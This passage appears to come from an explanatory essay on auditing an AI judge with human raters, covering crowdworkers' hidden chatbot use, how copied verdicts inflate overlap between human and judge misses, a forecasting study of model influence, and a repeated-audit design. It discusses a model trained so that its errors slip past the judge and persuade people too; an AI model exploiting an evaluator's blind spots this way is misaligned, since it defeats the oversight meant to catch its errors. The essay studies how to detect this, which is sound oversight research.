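Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use it, compared with four in 50 who weren't asked, but that difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for another group. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

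Self-reports of AI use are unreliable. All 150 Prolific participants in the three versions of the survey denied using AI, including the few whom the researchers had flagged. By contrast, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. People may be more willing to admit to using AI in general than in the survey they are being paid for.

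These figures describe people writing answers, and grading may be different. Raters accept or reject an answer with one click, so they have less work to hand over to a chatbot. But a rater who does consult one has no text to paste back, so copy-and-paste records may miss it.

The flagged participants also did worse on a multiple-choice question about the survey text. Only 67.4% got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others, although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. A grader who did that would supply an AI-written reason and a careless verdict. The verdict would be fairly independent of the judge's but of little use.

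There is some sign that raters use AI for grading itself. Wen and colleagues hired 20 people to check programs and kept ten after a training round, dropping those who were very careless or whose evaluations read like ChatGPT's. They also disabled copying so that raters couldn't paste a program into a chatbot.

### What borrowed verdicts do to the overlap

Suppose some raters in the invented audit copy a model's verdict and the rest judge for themselves as before. They might copy the judge itself, if it runs on a popular chatbot. Or they might copy another model that misses 30% of the wrong answers and has a phi of 0.60 with the judge, which means that it misses 85% of the judge's misses. The shares copied below are the survey figures, used only for illustration:

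| Verdicts copied | Overall miss rate, copying the judge | Conditional miss rate, copying the judge | Conditional miss rate, copying another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 65% | 65% |
| 8% | 29% | 68% | 67% |
| 34% | 27% | 77% | 72% |
| 84% | 22% | 94% | 82% |

Copying the judge does little damage at a rate of 8%. At 34%, raters catch 46 of the judge's 200 misses instead of 70, yet their overall miss rate falls because the judge is more accurate than they are. A developer who screens raters by overall accuracy would therefore tend to keep the ones who copy.

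Raters who only read a model's opinion before deciding will be affected less, but Shi and colleagues' raters still corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors after seeing its suggested answers. Xu and colleagues allowed some use of AI tools in their study of mixed tasks, which may have caused part of the overlap they found.

### Have model errors passed into human forecasts?

Borrowed errors can be studied on a larger scale in forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for their estimates on 568 questions that had since been settled.

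The three models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.77 on average. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and the shared outcome itself makes errors correlate. If half the events happened and two forecasters' estimates varied randomly and independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would still correlate at about 0.86. The 0.77 therefore doesn't show what share of their mistakes the models make for the same reasons.

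To see whether such errors had passed to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' estimates (a correlation of 0.20). But the models were often closer to the truth, so people could have moved towards their estimates by following the news.

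Spiro separated the two with a regression that predicts the crowd's movement from two gaps, one between its old forecast and the actual outcome and the other between its old forecast and the models' estimate. The coefficient on the second gap was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. For a gap of 10 points, the crowd therefore moved about 0.2 points towards the models, but the interval runs from 0.3 points away from them to 0.7 points towards them, so the result is consistent with no influence.

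The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site combines their forecasts with a median, which changes little if a minority copy a chatbot.

Timing is a bigger limitation. Many of the second forecasts probably date from a few months after the launch, when few people regularly consulted ChatGPT. The models from which Spiro collected estimates in 2025 didn't exist in early 2023, so no forecaster could have copied those estimates. We can infer very little from this result about raters who have had capable chatbots for years.

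In a third test, which the paper's title refers to, Spiro measured how much the models overestimated the probability of events in each of five subject areas, such as technology and health, and did the same for people. The two patterns correlated at 0.87 on questions settled before November 2022 and at −0.28 on later ones. The change could be due to chance (p = 0.92), since there were only five areas and one of them had only six later questions.

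Spiro suggests that models learned these biases from human writing. The early resemblance is uncertain (p = 0.053), but it can't have come from people copying chatbots that weren't yet available. Studdiford and Lupyan also found that people and models tend to make the same mistakes on everyday questions. Without a baseline, a match between human and model errors is therefore weak evidence of copying.

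### What a repeated audit would show

A developer can tell the two kinds of change apart by running the same audit every few months on a fresh sample of the current model's answers and on a fixed set of older answers, which she keeps private and gives to new raters each time. She should use the same version of the judge throughout, because a new version would miss different answers.

| What has changed | Fresh answers | Old answers, new raters |
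|---|---|---|
| Training favours the judge's misses | People's overall miss rate rises towards their conditional miss rate | No change |
| What persuades the judge also persuades people | Conditional miss rate rises as well | No change |
| Raters copy a model with errors like the judge's | Conditional miss rate rises | Conditional miss rate rises |

As a model improves, its remaining errors also fall on harder questions, which could raise the conditional miss rate on fresh answers even if nobody had trained it against a judge. Wen and colleagues' comparison suggests a control in which the developer trains a second copy of the model on correctness alone, using questions with known answers, and has people review its errors too. If the conditional miss rate rises only for the model trained against the judge, harder questions don't explain the rise.

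Both sets also need correct answers, to show whether raters have only become more lenient. The developer needs about 330 judge misses in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the conditional miss rate from 65% to 75%.

To find out whether raters are copying from chatbots, she needs questions with several possible wrong answers. She can ask raters to solve some of these themselves and record how often their wrong answers match each popular chatbot's. For a baseline, she can have similar people answer the same questions in a supervised room without AI.

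Suppose people who err in the supervised room give the same wrong answer as one chatbot 45% of the time, and people who err online match it 60% of the time. If copied errors always match, about 27% of the online errors are copied, because 0.27 × 100% + 0.73 × 45% is about 60%. Matches with other chatbots would probably rise too, since models often choose the same wrong answer, but the chatbot with the largest rise should be the one that raters are using.
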